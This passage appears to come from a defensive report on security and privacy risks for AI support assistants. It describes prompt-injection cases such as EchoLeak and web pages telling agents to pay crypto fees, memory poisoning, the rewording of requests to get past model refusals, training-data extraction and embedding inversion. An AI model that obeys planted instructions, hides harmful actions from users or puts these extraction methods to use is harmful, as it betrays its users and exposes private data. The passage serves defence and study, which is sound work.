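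Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, but the theft they describe is Aim Labs' demonstration.

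They also report that Copilot now strips embedded images and that style of link from outside content. This closes the route by which the data left but doesn't stop the model from following a command in an email.

### Attempts on the open web in 2026

Attackers have since planted commands on live websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises scans by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google searched successive versions of Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Many other injections were pranks or harmless requests, such as asking AI agents to write like a bird. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains.

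Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes prompt injections that Forcepoint found on web pages. One was meant to make coding agents delete files, another was meant to obtain secret keys, and a third contained full instructions for a $5,000 payment.

In July, the security company Zscaler reported a website for a fake programming library, with hidden text instructing visiting AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler tested the page on an agent with payment tools, running 26 models in turn, and four of them paid. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the requested fee, so they don't show that the page tricked any agent outside Zscaler's test.

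In public reports, researchers have had more success with these attacks than criminals. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, within ten days that July. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) cites recent incidents in which people manipulated Meta's customer-support agents with false or misleading information, though such manipulation doesn't require a command in a retrieved document. None of these accounts confirms that anyone lost money or data to such a command, but thefts of this kind could go unnoticed, so there may have been victims.

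### Memory that the agent writes itself

An agent's saved notes are a retrieval corpus, but an outsider doesn't need permission to edit them. The agent may read a web page, write a note about it and look up that note weeks later. *MemoryDojo* (2026) sets this out formally. Before session t, the system retrieves notes:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's prompt, Mₜ₋₁ is the memory from earlier sessions, ρ is the retrieval method and cₜ is the set of notes that the model receives. Suppose the agent reads a poisoned page in session 3. The page becomes part of that session's record, and the memory software may save some of its text in M₃. The software can then retrieve that text in session 4 or session 50, even if the user is doing something else and the page no longer exists. Unless the software recorded the source, the saved text looks like any other note.

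One bad entry therefore gives the attacker many chances. If the system retrieves it in a share q of later sessions and the model acts on it in a share s of those, the chance of at least one success in n sessions is

1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

With q = 0.2 and s = 0.1, an attack works in 2% of sessions and has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 sessions. This assumes that sessions are independent, which they rarely are, so the real chance could be well below 64%.

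Greshake and colleagues had already shown that an injection can persist in an application's memory. Their application stored part of an injection, behaved normally after a reset, and came under the attacker's control again when the user asked it to read its notes. Two later attacks shaped much of the research. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker places malicious entries directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base. In MINJA (2025), the attacker only sends queries, which lead the agent to write the malicious entries itself.

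*When Agents Remember Too Much* calls the assumptions behind this early work impractical because the attacker needs access to the memory store or to the victim's agent. That objection is fair when each user has a private memory, but it fails if the headphone company's assistant shares notes between customers, because any customer could then write to the memory used for all of them.

The 2026 studies mostly drop that assumption and deliver the poison through outside content. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside documents caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about the user, which could influence later conversations. Warnings in the prompt helped some models but not others, and attackers could adapt to them.

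An obvious defence is to check notes before saving them. *MemPoison* (2026) found that such checks work much less well against attacks that go beyond a single, openly false note. An attacker can write a note that matters only in a certain situation, or split the poison between notes. For instance, one note might say that a customer belongs to the loyalty scheme, and another that members of the scheme never need receipts. A check that examines one note at a time is unlikely to reject either.

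*Hidden in Memory* had better results with classifiers that read a model's activations. These classifiers ranked a random poisoned example above a random clean one 93% to 99% of the time, or 74% to 85% when they were trained on one model and used on another. A company that rents its model would have to leave this check to the provider.

Agents that save and retrieve notes freely do better on long tasks, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that this also makes them more vulnerable to memory poisoning. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection protect only partly against such attacks. A company can restrict what a support assistant saves with little loss. For example, the assistant could store a customer's preferred language and contact method in fixed fields, which have no room for a planted instruction about refunds.

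### Can a filter separate data from instructions?

The defences act at different points between the ticket and the tool:

| Defence | What happens to a command in a ticket | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting commands | A scanner removes the ticket before the model reads it | The attacker rewords the command |
| Training the model to rank sources | The model reads the command and ignores it | The model sometimes obeys anyway |
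| Separating planning from untrusted text | The model that chooses the actions never reads the ticket | The ticket can still supply false details |
| Limiting permissions | The model may obey, but the tool refuses | The attacker can do whatever the tool allows |

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no product will stop prompt injection completely. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which programmers can repair. Detectors, training and special markers all try to add a boundary between instructions and data that the model lacks. He is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword the instruction, as in EchoLeak's polite email.

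A filter that checks only the text must treat the sentence about refund requests the same way whether the head of support or a stranger wrote it, so it will either let the attack through or block a legitimate help page. Giving the filter the author of each passage solves that case, but the model still has to act on some of what outsiders write to answer their tickets.

This argument rules out a perfect filter, but a company can't use it to estimate whether one attack in three will succeed or one in 3,000. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly argues that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking particular cases.

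### How well trained models resist

Developers can train a model to rank its sources of instructions by giving it tasks in which a web page or email contradicts the user, and rewarding it for doing what the user asked. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) described an early defence that changed the model itself. Wallace and colleagues later extended the idea into an instruction hierarchy, which also covers users who try to override the operator.

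OpenAI now automates the attacks it trains against. It built an attacking model called GPT-Red and used it to train GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests also used GPT-Red, so they may favour a model that trained against it.

The security company Gray Swan held a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Gray Swan turned the contest attacks into a benchmark that measures the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

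| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published in 2026 by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan, December |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan, December |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI, September |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | Anthropic, July |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan, December |

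The December figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which also reports that Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models. Gray Swan (2026) funds its public tests itself but also does private evaluations for AI labs. GPT-5.6 Sol has two figures, which suggests that the test's attacks or settings varied between publications. Small gaps between rows therefore mean little, but the gap between 2% and 94% is large enough to matter to a company choosing a model.

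GPT-6 Astra's results also depended heavily on the attacker. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would give a rate of at most 3.2% over 15 attempts (15 × 0.21%), but the rate over 15 attempts was 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks, which came from people.

The ranking of models can change with the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own figures for indirect attacks, on which Luna did better than Sol (2.94% against 3.77%). On Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna did more than twice as badly as Sol. In a test that OpenAI had repeatedly revised to provoke bad behaviour, Sol followed unauthorised instructions on a message board 52% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

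An attacker who can open tickets all day can easily make more than fifteen attempts. The Decoder reported that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

#### Adding scanners around the model

Products often add separate software safeguards to the trained model. When Anthropic tested browser agents in May 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without these safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. Two months later, the figures for Opus 5 were 3.7% and 0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that one layer scans incoming content for commands and another blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both.

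The test had zero successes in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (roughly 3/129, at 95% confidence). They weren't a random sample, and real attackers will study these safeguards. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter says attackers already use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

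### Planning before reading

A company can also design the system to limit what a successful injection can do. A 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich separates planning from reading. One model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program of steps. A second model, with no tools, reads the untrusted text and fills in details. Ordinary code then runs the steps and tracks where each detail came from.

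Suppose an employee asks the system to reply to a ticket. The planning model writes four steps: fetch the ticket, extract the order number, look up the order and draft a reply to the customer on record. If the ticket contains a command to email the order list, the command can't add a fifth step, because the planning model never reads the ticket. The ticket can still contain somebody else's order number, so the code must also check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in.

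Microsoft's FIDES applies a related idea, information-flow control. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it alongside "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text for the model, and a detector called Prompt Shields. In a simple version of information-flow control, software gives each input a trust level and applies the rule

trust(action) = min(trust of every input that influenced it)

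It then blocks any action whose trust level is below what the action requires. If an email's recipient came from a forum post, the email would have the forum's trust level, however convincing the post was. Unlike a trained model, the rule gives the same result every time. But it protects only the actions it covers, and a ticket can still slant the summary an employee reads.

Fixed plans suit routine jobs better than open-ended ones. If an employee tells the assistant to carry out the request in a ticket, nobody can write the steps without reading the ticket. Help pages that should change the plan, such as the one on approval for large refunds, raise the same problem. The company has to put the rules from these pages in code or let the planning model read pages that only trusted staff can edit.

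### Limiting the damage

David C advises designers to assume that an injection will succeed and that, at worst, the attacker could use the assistant's tools directly. The company can then calculate how much it could lose. If the refund tool allows at most $50 per refund and 20 refunds a day without a supervisor, a hijacked assistant can give away up to $1,000 a day, whichever model in the table the company uses.

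He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a customer's ticket, the assistant could look up that customer's orders but nobody else's. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because an outside sender has no right to read a company's internal files.

It would also have stopped Copilot from answering questions that need both a client's email and an internal spreadsheet, which is the kind of task people buy it for. Asking the employee to approve each risky action would keep Copilot more useful, but this safeguard only works if she reads the requests before approving them.

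Attackers usually need several tries, so David C recommends logging the model's tool calls and investigating the ones that fail. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the job may not suit a language model. The headphone company might accept the risk for an assistant that reads the public forum and drafts replies for staff to check, but not for one that reads the forum and can issue unlimited refunds.

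## Private data read back out of models and retrieval systems

A support assistant that can't send email or issue refunds can still reveal private data in an ordinary answer. If another customer's phone number is in the model's parameters or in a passage the search returns, an attacker may be able to get it by asking questions, without planting a command.

A headphone company might fine-tune its model on a support ticket in which a customer, Dana, says that an earbud overheated and burnt her ear, and gives her phone number. The model has memorised the ticket if training made its text much more probable than that of a comparable ticket the model never saw. Extraction means getting the model to output memorised text, which would let a stranger learn Dana's number. Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a dataset. The attacker already has the ticket, or a good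 guess at its wording, and learns only that the company trained on it. This can still harm Dana if the company built the dataset from injury complaints, because membership then reveals that she made one.

A model can memorise text that nobody could extract in practice. If it gives each of the ten digits in Dana's number a probability of 0.9, it outputs the whole number in about 35% of tries (0.9¹⁰). At 0.3 per digit, the chance is about six in a million. That is 59,000 times the chance of a random guess being right, which is strong evidence of memorisation. But an attacker would need about 170,000 tries and wouldn't know which answer was right.

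The opposite mistake is to count predictable text as memorised. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had the open model OLMo 2 32B continue Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but also for 1.84% of comparable passages outside that data, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. The headphone company can make the same comparison by keeping some tickets out of training. If the model completes those just as well, it is predicting typical ticket wording rather than reproducing Dana's ticket from memory.

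### Why models memorise repeated and unusual text

Training a language model on a text makes the model more likely to generate it, and repeated copies increase that likelihood further. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that the increase is more than proportional to the number of copies. On average, models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

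Models memorise unusual text for a different reason. A model can predict most of a common sentence from similar sentences, so the training penalty is already low. Other text in the corpus doesn't help it predict a phone number, so it has to memorise the number to lower the penalty. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that examples with more rare words were memorised more. Dana's number is unusual, and if it is in her email signature, it is also repeated in every message she sends.

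Membership inference against a pretraining corpus is difficult because most texts occur only a few times and leave little trace. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tested literary sentences and found strong evidence of membership only for those with about a thousand copies or more. Sentences with that many copies are famous, so the effect of training on a particular corpus is hard to separate from the effect of fame. The study's largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had begun to show a trace that fame alone couldn't explain, so larger models may be easier to test.

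### From GPT-2 to production models

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected samples to which GPT-2 assigned a far higher probability than a second model did. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were verbatim training text. One contained a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. Some of the extracted strings each appeared in only one training document, although a string could occur several times within it.

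ChatGPT's post-training made memorised text harder to extract but did not remove it. Prompts that worked on other models drew almost no training text from ChatGPT, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a prompt that made it drop its conversational style and produce ordinary web text. This raised the rate at which it revealed training text 150-fold. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 training examples, which they confirmed by searching nine terabytes of public web data.

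In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They supplied the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. Two of the models refused until the researchers had tried many altered versions of the request. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

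| Model | Share of the book recovered | Altered requests needed | Cost of the continuation run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 0 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, and an attempt on a novel published after the models were trained failed with all four. The method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies.

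Fine-tuning can also bring memorised text back, much as it can undo a model's refusals. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries of Haruki Murakami's novels into prose. The models then reproduced parts of books by more than 30 other authors from summaries alone. GPT-4o's output covered 92% of *Coraline* in matching runs of at least five words, and 69% in runs of more than 50. Coverage averaged 49% across books and models, but over three quarters of that came from runs of five to nine words, which are much weaker evidence of copying. Models trained on machine-written stories instead of novels reproduced very little, which suggests the text came from pretraining.

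A bestseller is an easy target because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. Dana's ticket has no such copies, so these results don't show that a stranger could recover it. Customers are also unlikely to come across training text by chance. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave three open models everyday sentences that were not in their training data. At most 0.03% of the outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% in an attack that used the start of a training document as the prompt. With no prompt, or a single common word, the models often reproduced as much training text as under attack, but most of it was software licences, code and templates.

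### Contact details in fine-tuning data

A fine-tuning set is small, and developers often go through it several times, so each record has more influence than a web page in a pretraining corpus. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data and tried to extract them by giving the model the words that came just before. In one experiment with Gemma 2 2B, they used the same 50 details throughout and changed only the number of copies:

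| Copies in the training data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details extracted | 0% | 36% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

Other models needed more repetition. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost nothing at ten copies but 61.7% of the details at 50. All the models were small, and their training included a task that required them to list personal details, which may have made extraction easier. Still, ten copies is not many for a support archive, since a customer with a phone number in her signature can supply that many in one long exchange.

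The study also shows why a company shouldn't rely on membership tests to find its exposed records. One such test distinguished trained details from untrained ones almost perfectly in several models. But when Noor and colleagues used it to predict which trained details an attacker could extract, it scored 0.544, where 0.5 is chance.

### Planting examples to extract other people's

An attacker who can add examples to a fine-tuning set can make the rest of the set easier to extract. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a company that collects questions and answers from many contributors, one of whom is the attacker. The attacker knows the subject of the dataset but not which model the company will train, and afterwards sees only the text the model produces.

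The attacker submits ordinary questions with good answers as training examples. For each question, they add a second example in which someone asks for a question on that topic and the response is the original question. Training on these pairs teaches the model to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including ones that other people wrote. Once the model is in use, the attacker requests questions on a long list of topics, about 100 times per topic on average. A small model on the attacker's own computer scores how predictable the results are, and the attacker sends more requests for topics with less predictable results, because memorised questions are often harder to predict than generic ones.

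Furukawa and Oprea tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on a maths dataset and on a mixed maths and coding dataset. They added 100 planted examples to 5,040 ordinary ones and counted how many of the other contributors' questions came back almost word for word. These are the largest and smallest increases on each dataset:

| Model and dataset | Without planted examples | With 100 planted examples |
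|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, maths | 2.38% | 8.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 2.31% | 2.77% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, maths and coding | 1.21% | 5.53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths and coding | 1.19% | 1.28% |

In the first row, the number of exposed questions rises from roughly 120 to 425. Fifty planted examples did slightly better there, at 8.84%. With more requests, the attacker recovered 19.31% of the maths questions from Qwen2.5 7B. An attacker who could only chat with a company's model, and so couldn't write the answers, had less success, with a rate of 3.49% for Qwen2.5 14B on the maths dataset.

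Two details make the experiment less alarming for the headphone company. The main tests trained the models to predict both questions and answers, whereas developers usually train on the answers alone. Training only on answers reduced the leakage, although planted examples still increased it in most cases. The experiment also accepted matches with small differences in wording. A thief could still use a maths question with one word changed, whereas one wrong digit makes a phone number useless.

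They then tried to find the 100 planted examples among the 5,040 ordinary ones with three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that were planted) with recall (the share of planted examples that were flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best F1 score was 0.378, from a detector that read only the responses. Its recall was 0.388, so it missed about 61% of the planted examples. Its precision was 0.369, so about 63% of what it flagged was harmless. Most of the other set-ups found no planted examples at all.

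These filters were general-purpose. A company that knows about the attack could look for text that is the question in one example and the answer in another, but the attacker could respond by rewording one of the two. The cap on tickets per customer that limits other kinds of poisoning would be harder to get around.

### Reading a retrieval corpus through its answers

Private data can be easier to extract from a retrieval corpus than from a model's parameters, because the search puts the original text into the model's context, whether or not the model has memorised it. Of the 64 attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 16 are mainly meant to extract or infer private knowledge.

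The most direct approach is to ask the system for the stored passages. If the headphone company indexes old tickets and a stranger asks about overheating earbuds, the search may return Dana's ticket to the assistant. The stranger can then ask the assistant to repeat the text it was given. Spill the Beans, an attack in the survey, extracts stored documents this way.

Other attacks gather information without requesting a passage of text. IKEA uses questions that contain no jailbreak, and RAGCRAWLER uses connections it finds in the corpus to choose what to ask next. A competitor could ask the assistant about one fault after another and compile a list of every defect that customers had reported. Each question would look like a normal customer's, so a filter that examines prompts one at a time would be unlikely to detect the attack.

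A simple calculation gives an idea of how many questions this takes. If a corpus has N passages and each question retrieves k of them at random, then n questions reach an expected share of

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If each question retrieves five random passages from a corpus of 2,000, an attacker retrieves about 63% of the corpus with 400 questions and about 92% with 1,000. Real searches return popular passages repeatedly, which slows the attacker, but well-chosen questions speed up the extraction. The assistant also doesn't include everything it retrieves in its answers.

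Membership tests check whether a particular document is in the corpus. S²MIA compares the system's output with a record the attacker already has, and IA uses questions that the system can answer only if the document is in the corpus. Someone who suspects that Dana complained could ask what the company advises after a burn like hers and include a detail that only her ticket would contain. A specific answer suggests that the ticket is in the corpus. An attacker who steals the stored vectors can try to reconstruct the text from them without querying the system.

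### Removing copies and personal details

Deduplication makes memorisation less likely by reducing repetition, and Kandpal and colleagues found that it made models considerably safer against the attacks they tested. But in a comparison by Nasr and colleagues, two Pythia models trained on deduplicated data reproduced more training text than the ordinary versions (0.58% and 0.60% of their output, compared with 0.45% and 0.55%). One possible reason is that removing duplicate documents leaves passages that recur in otherwise different documents.

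The headphone company would have the same problem, because Dana's ten messages are all different and deduplication would keep all ten copies of her number. Before fine-tuning, the company should replace names, numbers and addresses with placeholders, since a support assistant doesn't need to learn them. The software that does this will miss some, and a story about a burnt ear may identify a customer even without her name.

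### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ were both zero, including Dana's ticket would make no difference. A larger ε allows a larger difference, and δ is a very small allowance for cases that exceed that limit. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the ticket was in the data. Ignoring δ, nothing the attacker learns from the model can raise that probability above e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

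| ε | Most that one record can multiply the probability of an outcome | Highest certainty the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 5, then, the guarantee alone is weak. Results in practice are much better, because the bound covers the worst case. Training software usually achieves differential privacy by capping how much each example can adjust the parameters and then adding random noise. With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, even when details had 50 copies. The cap alone was unreliable. It delayed extraction in some models, but they extracted 83.3% of the details at 50 copies from Gemma 3 1B with the cap and 61.7% without it.

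The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If it covers a single ticket and Dana wrote ten, the limit on the ten tickets' combined influence is 10ε, so an ε of 2 becomes 20. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents could appear up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. Its developers still detected no memorisation in a test of about a million training samples.

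Differential privacy still greatly reduces model quality. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 1B, and its developers rated it about equal to models trained without differential privacy some five years earlier. In Noor and colleagues' tests, private fine-tuning cut Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another from 78.8% to 47.4%, where guessing would score about 33%. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell less, from 86.5% to 73.8%.

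Private training can also make a model less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in the articles it then wrote. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were supported after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned no facts from the new articles. That loss would matter less to the headphone company, whose model gets its facts from retrieval. But private training works best with large datasets, and the company has only 5,000 tickets, so removing the phone numbers would take less work.

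### Checking permission before the search

A company can protect retrieved documents without weakening the model by searching only what the user is allowed to read. When a stranger asks about overheating earbuds, the software first limits the search to public pages and the stranger's own tickets, then looks for the closest passages among them, so Dana's ticket never reaches the model.

The alternative is to retrieve the ticket and instruct the model not to reveal it. The model's answer then depends on text the stranger shouldn't see, and the instruction only makes disclosure less likely, so an attacker can keep asking until it fails. Partial answers can also reveal a secret. If the retrieved text includes a policy that staff may offer unhappy customers up to 25% off, a customer can suggest one figure after another until the model rejects one.

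If a passage is absent from the model's input, its contents can't affect the model's answers, even if the model ignores every instruction. For that document, this is equivalent to differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0, and it doesn't reduce the quality of answers from other documents. Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that alignment alone doesn't prevent the extraction of private knowledge and that retrieval systems need access control.

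The software has to check the user's permissions before it searches. If it retrieves five passages and then deletes three that the user isn't allowed to read, a thin answer suggests that hidden documents on the subject exist. Saved answers need the same permissions as the passages they were based on, or an answer generated for an employee could later be shown to a customer.

Permission checks can't protect what a model learned in fine-tuning, because every user's question goes through the same parameters. A company that wants only some staff to see a record should therefore put it in the retrieval corpus rather than the fine-tuning set.

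### Limiting questions

Permission checks also don't stop someone from gradually copying everything they are allowed to read. The company can slow this down by limiting how many questions each account can ask. With a limit of 20 questions a day and five passages returned per question, one account can retrieve at most 100 passages a day, so copying a corpus of 2,000 passages takes at least 20 days. Someone with twenty accounts could do it in one day, though requiring a purchase for each account would make this more expensive.

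A daily query limit works better against attacks that need many queries. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker needed up to about 40,000 responses, and collecting that many at 20 a day would take one account more than five years. A membership test may need only one query, so no limit that customers would tolerate can prevent it.

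## What embeddings reveal and how similarity search is manipulated

Limiting questions doesn't help once somebody has copied the stored embeddings. The copy might come from an unprotected backup, or from an employee of the firm that hosts the vector database (the system that stores and searches embeddings). Each embedding is a list of numbers, and many developers have assumed that nobody could turn it back into text.

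### From a text to a ranking

An embedding model, also called an encoder, splits a text into tokens, computes a list of numbers for each token and combines these lists into a single vector, often by averaging them. Its developers train it on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the vectors of each pair closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

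Real vectors often have 768 or 1,536 numbers, but three are enough to show how the search ranks passages. Suppose the question "Can I return opened earbuds?" has the vector q = (2, 1, 2), which has a length of 3. The search compares it with each passage's vector d by cosine similarity, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖):

| Passage | Vector | Dot product with q | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
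| Returns policy | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 3 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Charging guide | (−1, 2, 2) | 4 | 3 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |
| Charging guide with a vector three times as long | (−3, 6, 6) | 12 | 9 | 12/27 ≈ 0.44 |

Cosine similarity ranks the returns policy first in every case. Some encoders rank passages by the dot product alone, which would put the charging guide first if its vector were long enough, and an attacker can exploit this dependence on vector length.

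### What an attacker gains from the vectors alone

Many vector databases store each passage's text beside its vector, because an AI assistant needs the text to write an answer. Anyone who copies such a database can read the text directly and doesn't need to recover it from the embeddings.

Embeddings become a separate target when the text is stored elsewhere or has been deleted. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, describe hosted databases that receive only vectors. The service returns the number of the closest document, and the customer looks up the text on its own machines. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, add that an organisation that keeps only vectors to hold less personal data may still be holding recoverable text. For example, if the headphone company deletes Dana's ticket at her request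 but not the ticket's vector, the text may still be recoverable.

An attacker can also manipulate the search by altering the vectors themselves. This changes which passages the assistant receives, even though the text of every help page stays the same.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris and colleagues reconstructed texts from their vectors with a method called Vec2Text. The attacker has a stolen vector e and can use the encoder φ that produced it, as anyone with an account can if the encoder is a commercial one. The aim is to find the text x whose own vector is most similar to the stolen one:

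x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Trying every text is hopeless, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ texts of 32 tokens. Vec2Text narrows the search in four steps:

1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts and trains a model to write a text when given its vector.
2. This model makes a first guess at the stolen text.
3. The attacker embeds the guess. A second model receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected version.
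4. The attacker repeats the third step, keeping a new version only if its vector is closer to the target.

For Dana's ticket, the first guess might be that a customer's headphones hurt her ear. The difference between the vectors would indicate roughly what was missing, such as heat, and the second model might then mention a burn in the next version. Embedding five million training texts of 70 tokens each cost $35 at 2023 prices.

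The table shows the share of texts recovered word for word. GTR is an open encoder, and ada-002 was OpenAI's encoder at the time.

| Encoder and text length | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections, following several versions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

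Exact recovery drops steeply as texts get longer, but an inexact reconstruction can still reveal a lot. At 81 tokens, the reconstructions shared most of their words with the originals (an F1 score of 84 out of 100). In a test on GTR vectors of clinical notes with invented patient names, Vec2Text recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names. One of the names it missed, "Rhona Arntson", came out as "Rhona Arpson".

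The attacker can also check a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the target vector. Two different texts almost never have the same vector, so a similarity of exactly 1 confirms the guess. Someone trying to extract a phone number from a language model can't confirm it this way. An attacker who had recovered all of Dana's ticket except the last two digits of her number could embed all 100 possibilities and see which one matched.

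### How well the results hold up

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments and mostly got the same results. They recovered 94.0% of the 32-token texts from GTR vectors and 8.1% of the 81-token texts from ada-002 vectors. But they recovered only 4.8% of the 32-token texts from ada-002 vectors, compared with 60.9% in the original study.

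The replication was imperfect because Seputis and colleagues had to use a model trained for texts of up to 128 tokens at both lengths. Morris and colleagues had trained another model for texts of up to 32 tokens but did not release it. Seputis and colleagues had no clear explanation for the 128-token model's poor performance at 32 tokens. Shortness alone can't be the reason, because the same model did very well on complete questions averaging 16 tokens. The 32-token texts were truncated passages, and the model may have performed poorly on text that breaks off mid-sentence.

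Their results were also weaker on unfamiliar subjects. For biomedical texts averaging 127 tokens, the reconstructions scored 8.6 on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. The original study had reported 22.8, though it may have used a different version of the model and a smaller sample.

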